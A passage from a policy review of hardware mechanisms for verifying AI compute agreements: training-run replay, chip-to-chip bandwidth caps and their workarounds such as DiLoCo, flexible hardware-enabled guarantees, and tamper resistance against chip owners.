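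A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement about secret data, such as "these weights came from this training procedure", in principle without revealing anything about the data beyond the statement itself. The obstacle is speed. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network on 16 inputs. At that rate, a single pass through a million images would take about 2.6 years.

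The trusted execution environments already in Nvidia's GPUs are far faster, and they cause little slowdown for work that stays inside the GPU. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, chips could also combine their separate signed records into one statement about a whole training run while keeping the exact figures private. But the verifier has to trust the hardware, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the attestation key from even one GPU can undo the guarantee.

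Shavit's alternative is a neutral cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. Later it loads the transcript itself into the cluster, which checks that the hashes match, replays the chosen segments, tests whether the run followed the rules and reports whether it passed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partial replay in such a cluster could verify practically any property of a training run, including its data and the model's design.

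The neutral cluster would have to be large. Replaying 5% of every frontier run in the time the original took would require about 5% as many chips as the developers use. These chips would also need to be compatible with the developers' chips, or the rounding differences would return. Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and suggests looking for tests that need less computation. For example, a verifier might ask for extra snapshots from the middle of a segment, which the developer could produce on its own machines if the transcript were genuine.

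## Limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth and cluster size

A limit on the links between chips is meant to make a prohibited training run impractical from the start, while letting each chip compute at full speed. Inspections and replays can expose such a run only after it has begun.

### Why large training runs need fast links

Developers usually spread a large training run over many chips using data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. For every weight, the group calculates a gradient, a number that indicates how the weight should change. The groups then average their gradients, apply the same update and start the next batch. Since each weight has one gradient, a full set of gradients takes up about as much space as the model itself.

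Take the earlier example of a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 32,000 chips over 90 days. Suppose the model has a trillion weights and each batch contains 16 million tokens (word fragments). Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one step needs:

6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> = 9.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

The chips would finish that in about 7.5 seconds. Divided into groups of 256, they would form 125 groups. At two bytes per gradient, each group would have to send at least two terabytes and receive as much at every step. Doing this in 7.5 seconds would require about 270 gigabytes a second (GB/s) in each direction. At 1 GB/s, each exchange would take 33 minutes, and the 90-day run would last about 66 years.

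### How a fixed set would work

The 1 GB/s figure comes from *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for technical solutions. BIS wanted small and medium-scale training to remain possible, and its example set included up to 256 AI chips, along with CPUs and network cards.

If a maker combined BIS's signatures with the encrypted links that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, the set could work like this:

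1. During assembly, the maker stores a signed list of all the members' public keys in each device.
2. When two devices connect, each sends the other a nonce, signs the one it receives, and checks the reply against the list.
3. If both checks pass, the devices agree on a shared secret and encrypt everything they send over the fast link.
4. All other traffic goes through a port that enforces the cap.

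The encryption stops an owner from letting two genuine members identify each other and then moving the cable to an outside chip. Blackwell GPUs, which have encrypted links, already contain part of the necessary hardware. For chips without encrypted links, O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random identity checks, which would be less secure.

Repairs are a problem for any fixed list of chips. If one chip in 20 failed each year, a set of 256 would lose about 13 annually, and a procedure for admitting replacements might also admit extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues describe an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip limits how many others it will communicate with, and a regulator can raise or lower that limit. This would make repairs easier, but the regulator would keep some control over the cluster after the sale.

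It is also unclear which component should enforce the limit. Cluster management software can monitor the whole network, but an owner could easily tamper with it. Switches and network cards are harder to alter, but they can monitor only the devices directly connected to them. If the cap covered only the direct links between chips, an owner might also get around it by routing data through the host's CPU.

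Getting around this limit would take less work than getting around licences, because the owner would not have to tamper with every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between sets. In the example above, one chip in each of the 125 sets, or about 0.4% of the 32,000 chips, might be enough if its connection were fast enough.

### Legitimate uses that would suffer

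Most chatbots would run normally, since a company can keep each copy of a model inside one set. A copy split across two sets would run much more slowly. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) calculates theoretical speed limits for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. With links of 50 GB/s per chip, the model could generate at most 67 tokens a second for one user, compared with about 1,200 at 900 GB/s. At 1 GB/s per chip, the limit would be little more than one token a second.

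Scientists who run a single simulation on thousands of chips would lose most of the benefit of using so many. Cloud companies would find it harder to rent 64 chips to one customer and 1,000 to the next. Routine transfers would also slow down. At 1 GB/s, moving 100 terabytes into a set of chips would take 28 hours.

### The A800 and H800

US export rules have already led Nvidia to slow the links between some of its chips. The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it passed a threshold for processing performance and could also transfer data at 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China that stayed below the bandwidth threshold. The A800 and H800 each had 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, down from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. Both did the arithmetic used for AI training as fast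 as the original chips.

The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3, a strong model with 671 billion weights, on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took about 250 billion operations per token. The run used 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than a third of the EU's threshold for high-impact models.

DeepSeek designed its training around the slower links. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications between chips and needs especially fast links. It also scheduled the work so that chips computed while data was in transit, which completely hid the delay from the main transfers between chips. To manage communication, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, leaving fewer for computation. Nobody has published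 a matching run on H100s, so the total slowdown is unknown.

The DeepSeek case is good evidence that a modest cut in link speed will not stop a capable developer, but much weaker evidence about a fixed set, because the H800 limit was far looser. DeepSeek fitted each eight-GPU server with eight network cards of 400 gigabits a second, so every chip could still send 50 GB/s to other servers. For 256 chips, that adds up to 12,800 GB/s, whereas BIS's example would limit the whole set to 1 GB/s. Under that cap, one exchange of DeepSeek-V3's gradients would have taken about 22 minutes.

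BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, after concluding that chips below the 2022 thresholds could be nearly as useful for training. In one reply in the rule's preamble, BIS says it kept the transfer-rate parameter, but the revised test uses only processing performance and performance density. A chip is now controlled if its processing performance is at least 4,800. Processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The A800 scores about 5,000 and the H800 about 15,800, so the new test covers both.

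The United States also had a legal limit on cluster size, but no hardware enforced it. Exporters needed a licence to supply chips for Chinese "supercomputers", which BIS defined by their total performance within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, says DeepSeek's cluster for V3 probably broke this rule. BIS has said the definition does not cover computers linked over long distances through the internet, a setup some developers now use to train models.

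### Training with much less communication

Groups of chips can train separately and combine their results occasionally, instead of averaging gradients at every step. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then average the changes in their weights and use the result to update a shared model. In the main experiment, eight groups synchronised every 500 steps and matched the quality of ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The largest model tested had only 400 million weights.

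The company Prime Intellect scaled up the method in 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Training used up to 14 groups of eight H100s on three continents. The groups synchronised every 100 steps and compressed the data to eight bits per weight, which together cut communication by a factor of about 400. With machines on all three continents, the chips did useful work about 83% of the time.

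Later work has reduced peak bandwidth and increased model size. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 2025 DeepMind result in which the groups synchronised part of the model at a time while they kept training, and reached similar performance with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In March 2026 a group of developers released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that they had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's total and less than a hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>.

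If DiLoCo worked equally well at the scale of the trillion-weight example, a cap of 1 GB/s would slow training only slightly. The chips would synchronise every 500 steps, after about an hour of computing, and each exchange would take about eight minutes if the data were compressed to four bits per weight. Training would take 13% longer if the chips waited for each exchange to finish, and the delay would be smaller if they kept computing.

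It is uncertain whether the method would work that well with the example's 125 groups, since DiLoCo's developers found diminishing returns beyond eight. The public runs have been small, but this is weak evidence of a technical limit, because the organisations behind them had far fewer chips than a frontier developer. Frontier developers also have their own reasons to improve these methods. O'Gara and colleagues report strong interest in training across several distant data centres, and they expect better methods to weaken cluster limits and workload checks more than licensing or location checks.

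### Tighter caps and smaller sets

One response is to set the cap much lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes network equipment with a physical switch that sets the speed to either a normal level, such as 400 gigabits a second, or a very low one, such as one megabit a second. Inspectors could confirm the setting with cameras, without seeing what the chips were doing. The table shows how each speed would affect one set of chips and a model with a trillion weights.

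| Speed into or out of the set | Gradients at 16 bits each | Gradients compressed to 4 bits | New weights at 8 bits each | Text, at four bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 12.5 billion tokens a second |
| 1 GB/s | 33 minutes | 8 minutes | 17 minutes | 250 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 93 days | About 31,000 tokens a second |

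At one megabit a second, the groups could complete only one exchange of compressed gradients in a 90-day run. The set could still serve several hundred chatbot users at once, although a busy set might need more bandwidth. Loading a new model at that speed would take the owner three months, so inspectors would have to permit and supervise periods at a higher speed.

Regulators could also make the sets smaller. In DiLoCo, every group holds a whole copy of the model, and conventional training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight for the weights, gradients and running averages. Running a finished model can take as little as one byte per weight. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, could therefore run a model with a trillion weights but train one with only about 80 billion. A set of 256 could train one with more than a trillion. Developers could split each copy across several sets, but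 they would have to send data between sets many times within each step. Small sets would also slow mixture-of-experts models, which generate text fastest when spread over many chips. Newer chips have more memory, so regulators would have to keep reducing the number of chips permitted in each set.

Ansari found no quantitative study of which threshold would block frontier training while allowing legitimate high-performance computing. These calculations suggest that 1 GB/s is too loose for sets of 256 chips, but they do not establish a safe alternative.

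Whether a bandwidth limit that developers can partly work around is worthwhile depends on the policy it replaces. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that networking limits could ease the trade-offs of denying countries AI chips altogether. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would give easier export terms to chips with security features that help prevent smuggling or hinder misuse, and a fixed set might qualify as such a feature. Even an imperfect cap adds cost and delay if the chips would otherwise be sold without restrictions, but if they would otherwise be banned, selling them with a cap would give more computing power to developers who can train with little communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues see modest near-term benefits, and recommend bandwidth limits only alongside a way to track or limit total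 computing.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning needs less communication between most of the chips. Many chips run the current model to produce attempts at a task, and software scores the attempts. A smaller group of chips uses the scores to update the weights, then sends out the updated model. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes, and the chips producing attempts do not need to exchange gradients with one another. In 2025, Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on computers connected over the internet.

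New weights are the largest transfer. At 1 GB/s, each set could receive the trillion-weight model's new weights in 17 minutes and keep producing attempts with the old ones in the meantime. BIS's example would allow even faster updates, because it requires a cap in only one direction. If only outgoing data were capped, the sets producing attempts could receive weights at full speed and return text well below the limit. The set that updates the weights would have to send them more slowly, and other sets could pass them on only within their own outgoing caps. A limit of one megabit a second on incoming data would be a much greater obstacle, unless the developer changed only a small add-on to the model.

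Inference is even harder to restrain with a bandwidth limit. A company could run a separate copy of a model in every set and connect the copies by text, so a cap that allowed ordinary chatbots would also allow thousands of AI agents to work together. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which Ansari lists among the ways around training thresholds. If that work fits inside one set, a cap on traffic between sets does not affect it.

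## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees with updatable rules

Licences, meters and bandwidth caps each build one kind of control into a chip, years before anyone knows which kind will be useful. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out an alternative, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in reports of August 2024 and April 2025. It would put a small general-purpose computer beside the AI chip, and updatable software on that computer would control what is measured, reported or blocked.

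### Inside the enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the enclosure holds the AI chip, all its memory, and the guarantee processor. All traffic passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt outgoing data for a chosen recipient and check who sent incoming data. It also holds a private key, which it uses to sign statements about what the chip has done.

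If sensors detect a break-in, the device erases its secrets, including that key. The intruder may still have a working chip but cannot use it to sign statements or decrypt data meant for the original device. In a harsher setting, the device would also ruin the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The designers keep the tamper circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger the tamper circuit remotely.

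The guarantee processor can be much simpler than a GPU, which makes it easier to trust. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open source, so that outsiders can study it and compare it with scans of randomly selected devices. The processor needs a reliable clock, a random number generator and enough computing power to redo a small sample of the chip's arithmetic.

The rules of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee are part of its firmware. The mechanism accepts new firmware only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it, and it could block the chip if the owner goes too long without installing an update. The designers suggest a limit of about three months, which a later update could change.

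### A training limit between two rivals

Suppose developers A and B agree that for a year neither will train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nobody has carried out such an exchange, but the 2025 reports describe all the pieces:

1. The developers write the rule as open-source firmware. Each compiles it and confirms that the two copies have the same hash.
2. Each loads the firmware as a "binding commitment", which the owner cannot remove until it expires. So that neither has to go first with its whole stock, they take turns committing a tenth of their chips at a time.
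3. Each guarantee processor signs a statement giving its rule and the expiry date. The other developer checks the signatures.
4. A trains a model on 24,000 chips for 90 days. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, the run takes about 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The guarantee processors keep count, and would block any step that took the model past the limit.
5. The guarantee processors add up their records and sign a short certificate. It gives the hash of the finished model and states that training took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

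B receives only the certificate. It would look the same if A had used 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and it does not reveal the model's design, its data or how many chips A used.

But the certificate covers only one model. If A owned another 16,000 chips, they could perform about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year, twice the limit. The guarantee processors on those chips would also have to report how the chips were used, including when they were idle. As with any meter, B would also need a reliable list of A's chips.

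### Four ways to build it

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes, from software that developers could use soon to new silicon:

| Route | Security | Delay | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a trusted execution environment | Weak against an owner with laboratory equipment; cannot stop the owner from running other software | Near-term, if auditors can read the logs | That of confidential computing, usually small for work inside the GPU |
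| Firmware on processors the chip already has | Better, but a well-timed voltage glitch can defeat the signature check on some devices | 2–4 years if integration is easy | No estimate |
| Add-on hardware | Depends on the enclosure, since an attacker may separate the add-on from the chip | 2–4 years if integration is easy | About 0.5% of an H100's computing power to encrypt its PCIe traffic |
| New silicon or circuit board | Best | 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier | About 3% to encrypt NVLink traffic, or 11% for all memory traffic |

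The longest delay consists of one to four years to change all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier work. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, flexHEGs would have displaced the older chips between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. Only the faster routes could have come close to meeting that date.

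They favour an add-on based on the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Modern cards already contain encryption circuits and programmable processors, and can read a GPU's memory directly. They are also replaceable. Amazon, for example, has been fitting its own cards to Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. But Nvidia's confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from reading GPU memory, so a secure version of the add-on would probably need Nvidia's help.

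A network card also cannot monitor traffic that stays on the NVLink connections inside a rack. This may not matter much for a compute limit. At the H100 rate used above, 72 chips could perform only about 2.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 90 days, less than 1/400 of the limit, so the card could count them all as running at full speed. The missing traffic matters more for a rule about how a developer trains a model, because the card would have to rely on what it could read from the chips' memory.

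### Describing a computation

The guarantee processor can enforce a compute limit by counting operations, but to enforce a rule against a particular training method, it must identify what the chip is computing. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare their work as a compute graph, a list of operations that shows which blocks of data went into each one and what came out. The guarantee processor would then check the graph for forbidden patterns.

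A developer could declare the whole graph in advance or report each operation as it happens. Declaring the graph in advance lets the device reject a job before it starts, but it does not suit mixture-of-experts models, in which the data determine which parts of the network run. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend focusing research on step-by-step logging.

The device also has to confirm that the declarations are true, which it can do by redoing randomly chosen pieces of the arithmetic. Its proposers suggest giving it about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell GPU. If that let it check one operation in 192, a developer who falsified 1,000 operations would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping every check. This assumes the device can read the chip's real inputs and outputs. The device would also have to allow for the rounding differences that complicate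 replays of training runs, since its circuits might round differently from the GPU's.

Simpler methods are available in the meantime. An auditor could read the logs by hand, though this would reduce the developer's privacy. A classifier could look for suspicious patterns of use, though it would have the weaknesses seen in the workload experiments. The device could also allow access to the chip only through a restricted set of programming tools, so that some prohibited jobs would be impossible to write. The last method would give fewer false alarms, but developers would have to change how they work.

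### Combining records across a cluster

A single chip in a large run only multiplies matrices, so the guarantee processors have to share information. Before a job, the developer declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send data to, creates a random session key and sends them an encrypted copy of it. It then encrypts its outgoing data with the session key.

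With one key per sender, Developer A's 24,000 chips would need 24,000 session keys, whereas a separate key for every possible pair would take about 288 million. But an attacker who broke into one device would get the session keys of every device that sent data to it, and could read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device occasionally use its permanent key to sign a hash of what it has sent, which would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping.

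Some network switches add up the gradients that pass through them. A switch cannot do this with encrypted data, so it would need its own guarantee processor.

For a compute limit, the devices can pass along their operation counts, as in the metering scheme described earlier, and then combine them into one signed statement that the total was below the limit.

A complete compute graph is too large to pass around in this way. The devices would have to divide the checking among themselves, perhaps each time the developer saved a copy of the model. Nobody has yet designed the protocol for this.

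### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The *Memo* of August 2024 promised automatic checks without registries or inspections. In their interim report that month, Petrie and colleagues added that the device would never send information to anyone without its owner's permission. They also proposed always letting owners return to a permanently approved baseline, such as a limit on cluster size, if later rules became too intrusive.

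By April 2025 the same four authors had concluded that key parts of this vision were probably infeasible, at least for early versions. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they argue that many safety properties are too vague for a device to check automatically, so developers will have to share some information with an authority. They also argue that nobody could justifiably trust the device to be flawless before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to check devices in person, which would require knowing who owned them and where they were.

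The proposal also drops, for now, the idea of restricting future updates. To stop an update from adding surveillance, the device would need a precise definition of surveillance and permanent firmware to enforce it, and any mistake in that firmware would also be permanent.

The 2025 reports therefore treat automatic enforcement as one option among several. A flexHEG could instead only produce evidence and leave governments to decide how to respond to a violation. This version is more believable because a flaw in the device would no longer undermine the whole system. But it loses much of what distinguished the original idea from ordinary arms control, which also relies on declarations, inspections and the threat of a response.

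Dalrymple has kept a stricter definition. In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, he counted a device as a flexHEG only if its owner trusted it not to violate confidentiality. He divided the question of feasibility into six smaller problems and said not all of them were completely solved.

### Failure, overhead, intent and updates

All of a chip's traffic passes through one guarantee processor, so a fault in that processor would stop the chip. Training runs on large clusters are already interrupted often. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If 1% of guarantee processors failed each year, developer A's 24,000-chip cluster would have about one extra failure every day and a half. That seems tolerable if staff can replace the processor quickly, but less so if it shares a sealed enclosure with many chips.

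A security flaw is more worrying, because every device would probably share it. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and act on a majority vote. This protects against a backdoor in one manufacturer's processor, but not against a mistake in the rule itself. They also argue that the device need not be perfect if cheating is costly enough and inspectors, spies and whistleblowers might discover it. This argument works better for gathering evidence than for enforcing rules, since a state that openly abandons a treaty no longer cares about being caught.

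The slowdown is still unknown. The percentages in the table come from multiplying each link's bandwidth by about 75 operations per byte and dividing by the H100's peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. They exclude the time a guarantee processor would spend inspecting data, and any delay to incoming data while the processor finishes sending. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions and 5% if regulations required it. By those limits, encrypting all memory traffic would be too expensive without dedicated circuits, and encrypting NVLink would be borderline.

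Blackwell GPUs can already encrypt NVLink traffic, but Nvidia's own hardware manages the encryption, so this does not show how much an independent guarantee processor would slow the link. As a fallback with less overhead, Petrie and Aarne propose that devices authenticate a random sample of messages. An attacker could then read the traffic and would have some chance of changing it undetected.

However well it was engineered, the device could not determine why someone ran a computation. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The proposal acknowledges this limit and would rely on inspections and intelligence gathering for the context that the chip lacks.

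Developers could also follow a rule while defeating its purpose. A developer might train ten models, each just under the computing limit, and send each question to whichever model handles it best. The guarantee processors would treat these as ten unrelated models. The paper argues that using smaller models should limit how capable the combined system can become, and that regulators could ask developers what each model was for. It also considers it somewhat unlikely that combining or further training models outside the guarantee system would improve them more than a tenfold increase in computing would. Regulators worried about models trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations could therefore set the limit at 10<sup>26</sup>. The tenfold estimate is a judgement rather than an experimental result, so it is a weak basis for a precise threshold.

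If chip owners can decline updates, they can keep an old version with a known loophole. If they can't, whoever signs the updates can impose new restrictions, remove old ones, and change who approves the next update. Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures to replace the firmware completely than to make a small change to a number within a set range. Extra signatures would not stop a large enough group of signers from approving a bad rule.

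A permanent baseline would protect owners, but nobody could reliably fix a flaw in it. Binding commitments avoid part of this problem because A and B choose the rule themselves and it expires. They would still have to decide whether they could jointly approve an emergency repair before it expires. Allowing this would also let them agree to weaken the rule. That would be acceptable in a private bargain, but not if other countries were relying on the rule.

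### Funding and working parts

The largest known round of funding came in late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, with $2.7 million from the investor Jaan Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute and $0.4 million from Blake Borgeson. It recommends $1.23 million for the engineering firm Amodo Design, $1.34 million for two projects at the company Earendil, and smaller grants for several universities and TamperSec, which develops enclosures. Longterm Wiki's grant page for Saturn Data records another $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for prototypes.

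The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned the 2025 reports. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists an active project on "Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification", under a scheme that initially provides up to £500,000. It does not describe the project as a flexHEG.

These sums are small compared with the cost of a working system, which Petrie and Aarne put at $10 million to $100 million. They estimate that the separate parts would take roughly 40 to 90 person-years in total, not counting the work of combining them. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple still present the verification technology as something to develop, and argue that it could allow wider exports of AI chips.

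The prototypes so far cover only parts of the design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. The power-measuring prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention cannot read or encrypt the chip's data.

Other groups have worked on tamper protection. In a post seeking an engineer to design and prototype hardware for TamperSec, Jonathan H wrote that TamperSec's enclosure prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. A talk at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference described tests, using commercially available products, of ways to make a GPU destroy itself when a sensor detects tampering.

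| Part of a flexHEG | Built | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about software | Attestation in commercial CPUs and GPUs | Automatic checks of a whole training run |
| Encrypted traffic | Network cards and recent Nvidia servers | Encryption under a guarantee processor's control |
| Guarantee processor | Open-source roots of trust that could serve as a base; the power-measuring prototype | A processor that monitors all of a chip's traffic at full speed |
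| Rule language | Existing tools that describe AI programs as graphs | A language for guarantees, with checks that the chip did what the developer declared |
| Enclosure | Sealed devices for small cryptographic processors; early work for GPUs | A tested enclosure for a chip that gives off about a kilowatt of heat |

No flexHEG had reached fabrication when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, so there are still no results for a chip, a guarantee processor and an enclosure working together.

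## How well chips withstand an owner who wants to tamper with them

Licences, meters and guarantee processors fail if the chip's owner can alter them cheaply. Nobody sells AI chips with these mechanisms yet, so the evidence on tamper resistance comes from analyses of likely attackers, security standards for other devices, and tests of protective technology developed mostly for smaller, cooler hardware.

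### The owner as attacker

Most chip security protects a device's user from someone else, but in governance the user may be the attacker, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. A thief who steals a bank's encryption device has to extract its keys before the bank notices and cancels them, but the owner of 10,000 AI chips can take 50 to a laboratory, ruin most of them while learning how they work, and spend a year on the attack without anyone noticing that the chips are missing.

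Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features, which Nvidia designed for cloud customers, do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack.

Owners also differ in how much they fear discovery. Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to rely on a few trusted employees, since any of them might report it, although Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests involved dozens. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, while one that had openly abandoned the treaty could use thousands and ignore the inspectors.

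Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers and argues that each calls for a different standard of protection:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Standard of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial actor avoiding fees or reporting | Mostly software: weak firmware checks, errors in licence logic, disguised workloads | Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot, so that evasion costs more than compliance |
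| Well-funded non-state group | Selective physical attacks with equipment on general sale, such as inducing faults or inferring secrets from power use | Hardened circuits or enclosures, so that evasion still costs more than compliance |
| State | Laboratory analysis and alteration of individual chips; compromise of the supply chain | Tampering leaves traces that inspectors or auditors can find |

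The tiers are a useful guide to capability, but they don't determine which standard a policy needs. A state that smuggles chips belongs in the third tier, but inspectors will never see those chips, so evidence of tampering would not help. The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* falls between tiers. It is a secret, non-state project with $1 billion to spend that aims to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

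According to O'Gara and colleagues, the microscopes and ion-beam tools that can image or alter a chip are getting cheaper, but smaller circuits and extra layers of metal make any particular feature harder to find and change. The same complexity makes it harder for a defender to spot a hidden alteration.

### Sensors, meshes and erasure

A sealed enclosure can have a fine conducting track running through its walls. Cutting or drilling the wall changes the track's electrical properties, and a circuit inside detects the change. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages or sudden temperature changes. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and measures how they reflect, although Petrie and Aarne note that tests of one such prototype had used only metal probes.

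Sensors need power, so an attacker might wait until the device is unplugged. Designers can add a battery, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the chips powered even during shipping, much as trucking companies keep some goods refrigerated.

A physically unclonable function (PUF) doesn't need a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce, such as the exact electrical properties of an enclosure's mesh. The device measures the mesh each time it starts. If someone has drilled through it, the measurements differ and the device can no longer derive the key. But Petrie and Aarne warn that this check may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. A device could use both methods, deriving the key at start-up and then monitoring the mesh continuously. *Open Problems in Technical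 AI Governance* adds that a PUF could let a chip prove remotely that nobody has tampered with it.

A device that detects tampering can erase its secrets, as a flexHEG would. But a smuggler may want only the chip's computing power. In that case, erasure helps only if the chip cannot run without one of the erased secrets, such as a key that decrypts its firmware.

The alternative is to disable the chip permanently. Besides the fuses proposed for flexHEGs, designers could add parts that damage the chip electrically, which would be easier to retrofit than fuses. Some of the GPU self-destruction tests described at Security BSides Las Vegas failed to destroy the chip, and the speaker said such a product would need safety permits.

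Repeating security circuits across the die is a defense that doesn't require an enclosure. In the off-switch design with thousands of security blocks, an attacker has to defeat one block after another. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes placing each block's security circuits right next to the logic they control, so that editing one risks ruining the other. It also notes that the features of leading chips are too small for most common editing tools to resolve. These design arguments are sensible, but they haven't been tested.

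### What certification levels test

Payment terminals are a good comparison because a dishonest shopkeeper possesses the device. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) are based on the premise that an attacker with enough time and effort can defeat virtually any physical barrier. Terminals must stop working and erase sensitive data when someone breaks in, whether by drilling, using solvents or going through a ventilation opening. They must also resist eavesdropping on a customer's PIN even if the sales clerk is helping the attacker.

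Laboratories score each attack by the time, expertise and equipment it takes. The PCI Security Standards Council requires a score of at least 35 points for stealing the keys that protect PINs. At least 15 of those points must come from "initial exploitation", which means carrying out the attack once someone has worked out how. A terminal that was hard to study but easy to attack afterwards would therefore fail. For card-account keys, the minimums are 26 and 13.

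A 2025 rule change means terminals may keep some keys after tampering if extracting them would destroy the processor and would not expose past data (Malone, 2025, *Just Published*). The same exception would be risky for AI chips, because an owner could destroy one chip to extract its attestation key, then use the key to sign false reports for a chip that no longer existed.

Hardware security modules, which store and use cryptographic keys for banks and other organisations, are often certified under the US government standard FIPS 140. AMD's *Physical Security* describes the upper levels of the standard's current version. Level 3 requires individually identifiable seals, and the device must erase unprotected secrets immediately when it detects tampering. Level 4 extends detection to the whole enclosure and adds protection against deliberately induced faults.

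As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at Level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of these devices, though someone had broken an older IBM product, and it was unclear how well the four would withstand an attack by a state. A similar certificate for AI chips would be useful evidence, but it would need different tests. Existing tests mainly check whether an attacker can extract a device's secrets, while a regulator would also need to know whether an attacker could run the chip without its licence check.

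### Ten chips and 100,000 chips

One broken chip rarely defeats a limit on large training runs, because the owner needs thousands. The average cost of unlocking a chip is:

cost per chip = research cost ÷ number of chips + cost of attacking each one

Suppose an attacker spends $20 million learning how to defeat a design. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable estimate for an AI chip.

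| Type of attack | Extra cost of each chip | Average cost for 10 chips | Average cost for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult physical attack | $50,000 | $2.05 million | $50,200 |
| Easier physical attack | $5,000 | $2.005 million | $5,200 |
| Software flaw or shared secret | $10 | About $2 million | $210 |

For ten chips, all three attacks cost about the same, and none would be a sensible way to get computing power. For 100,000 chips, the research cost per chip is negligible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, the difficult attack would cost more per chip than the chip, while the easier one would add only 17%.

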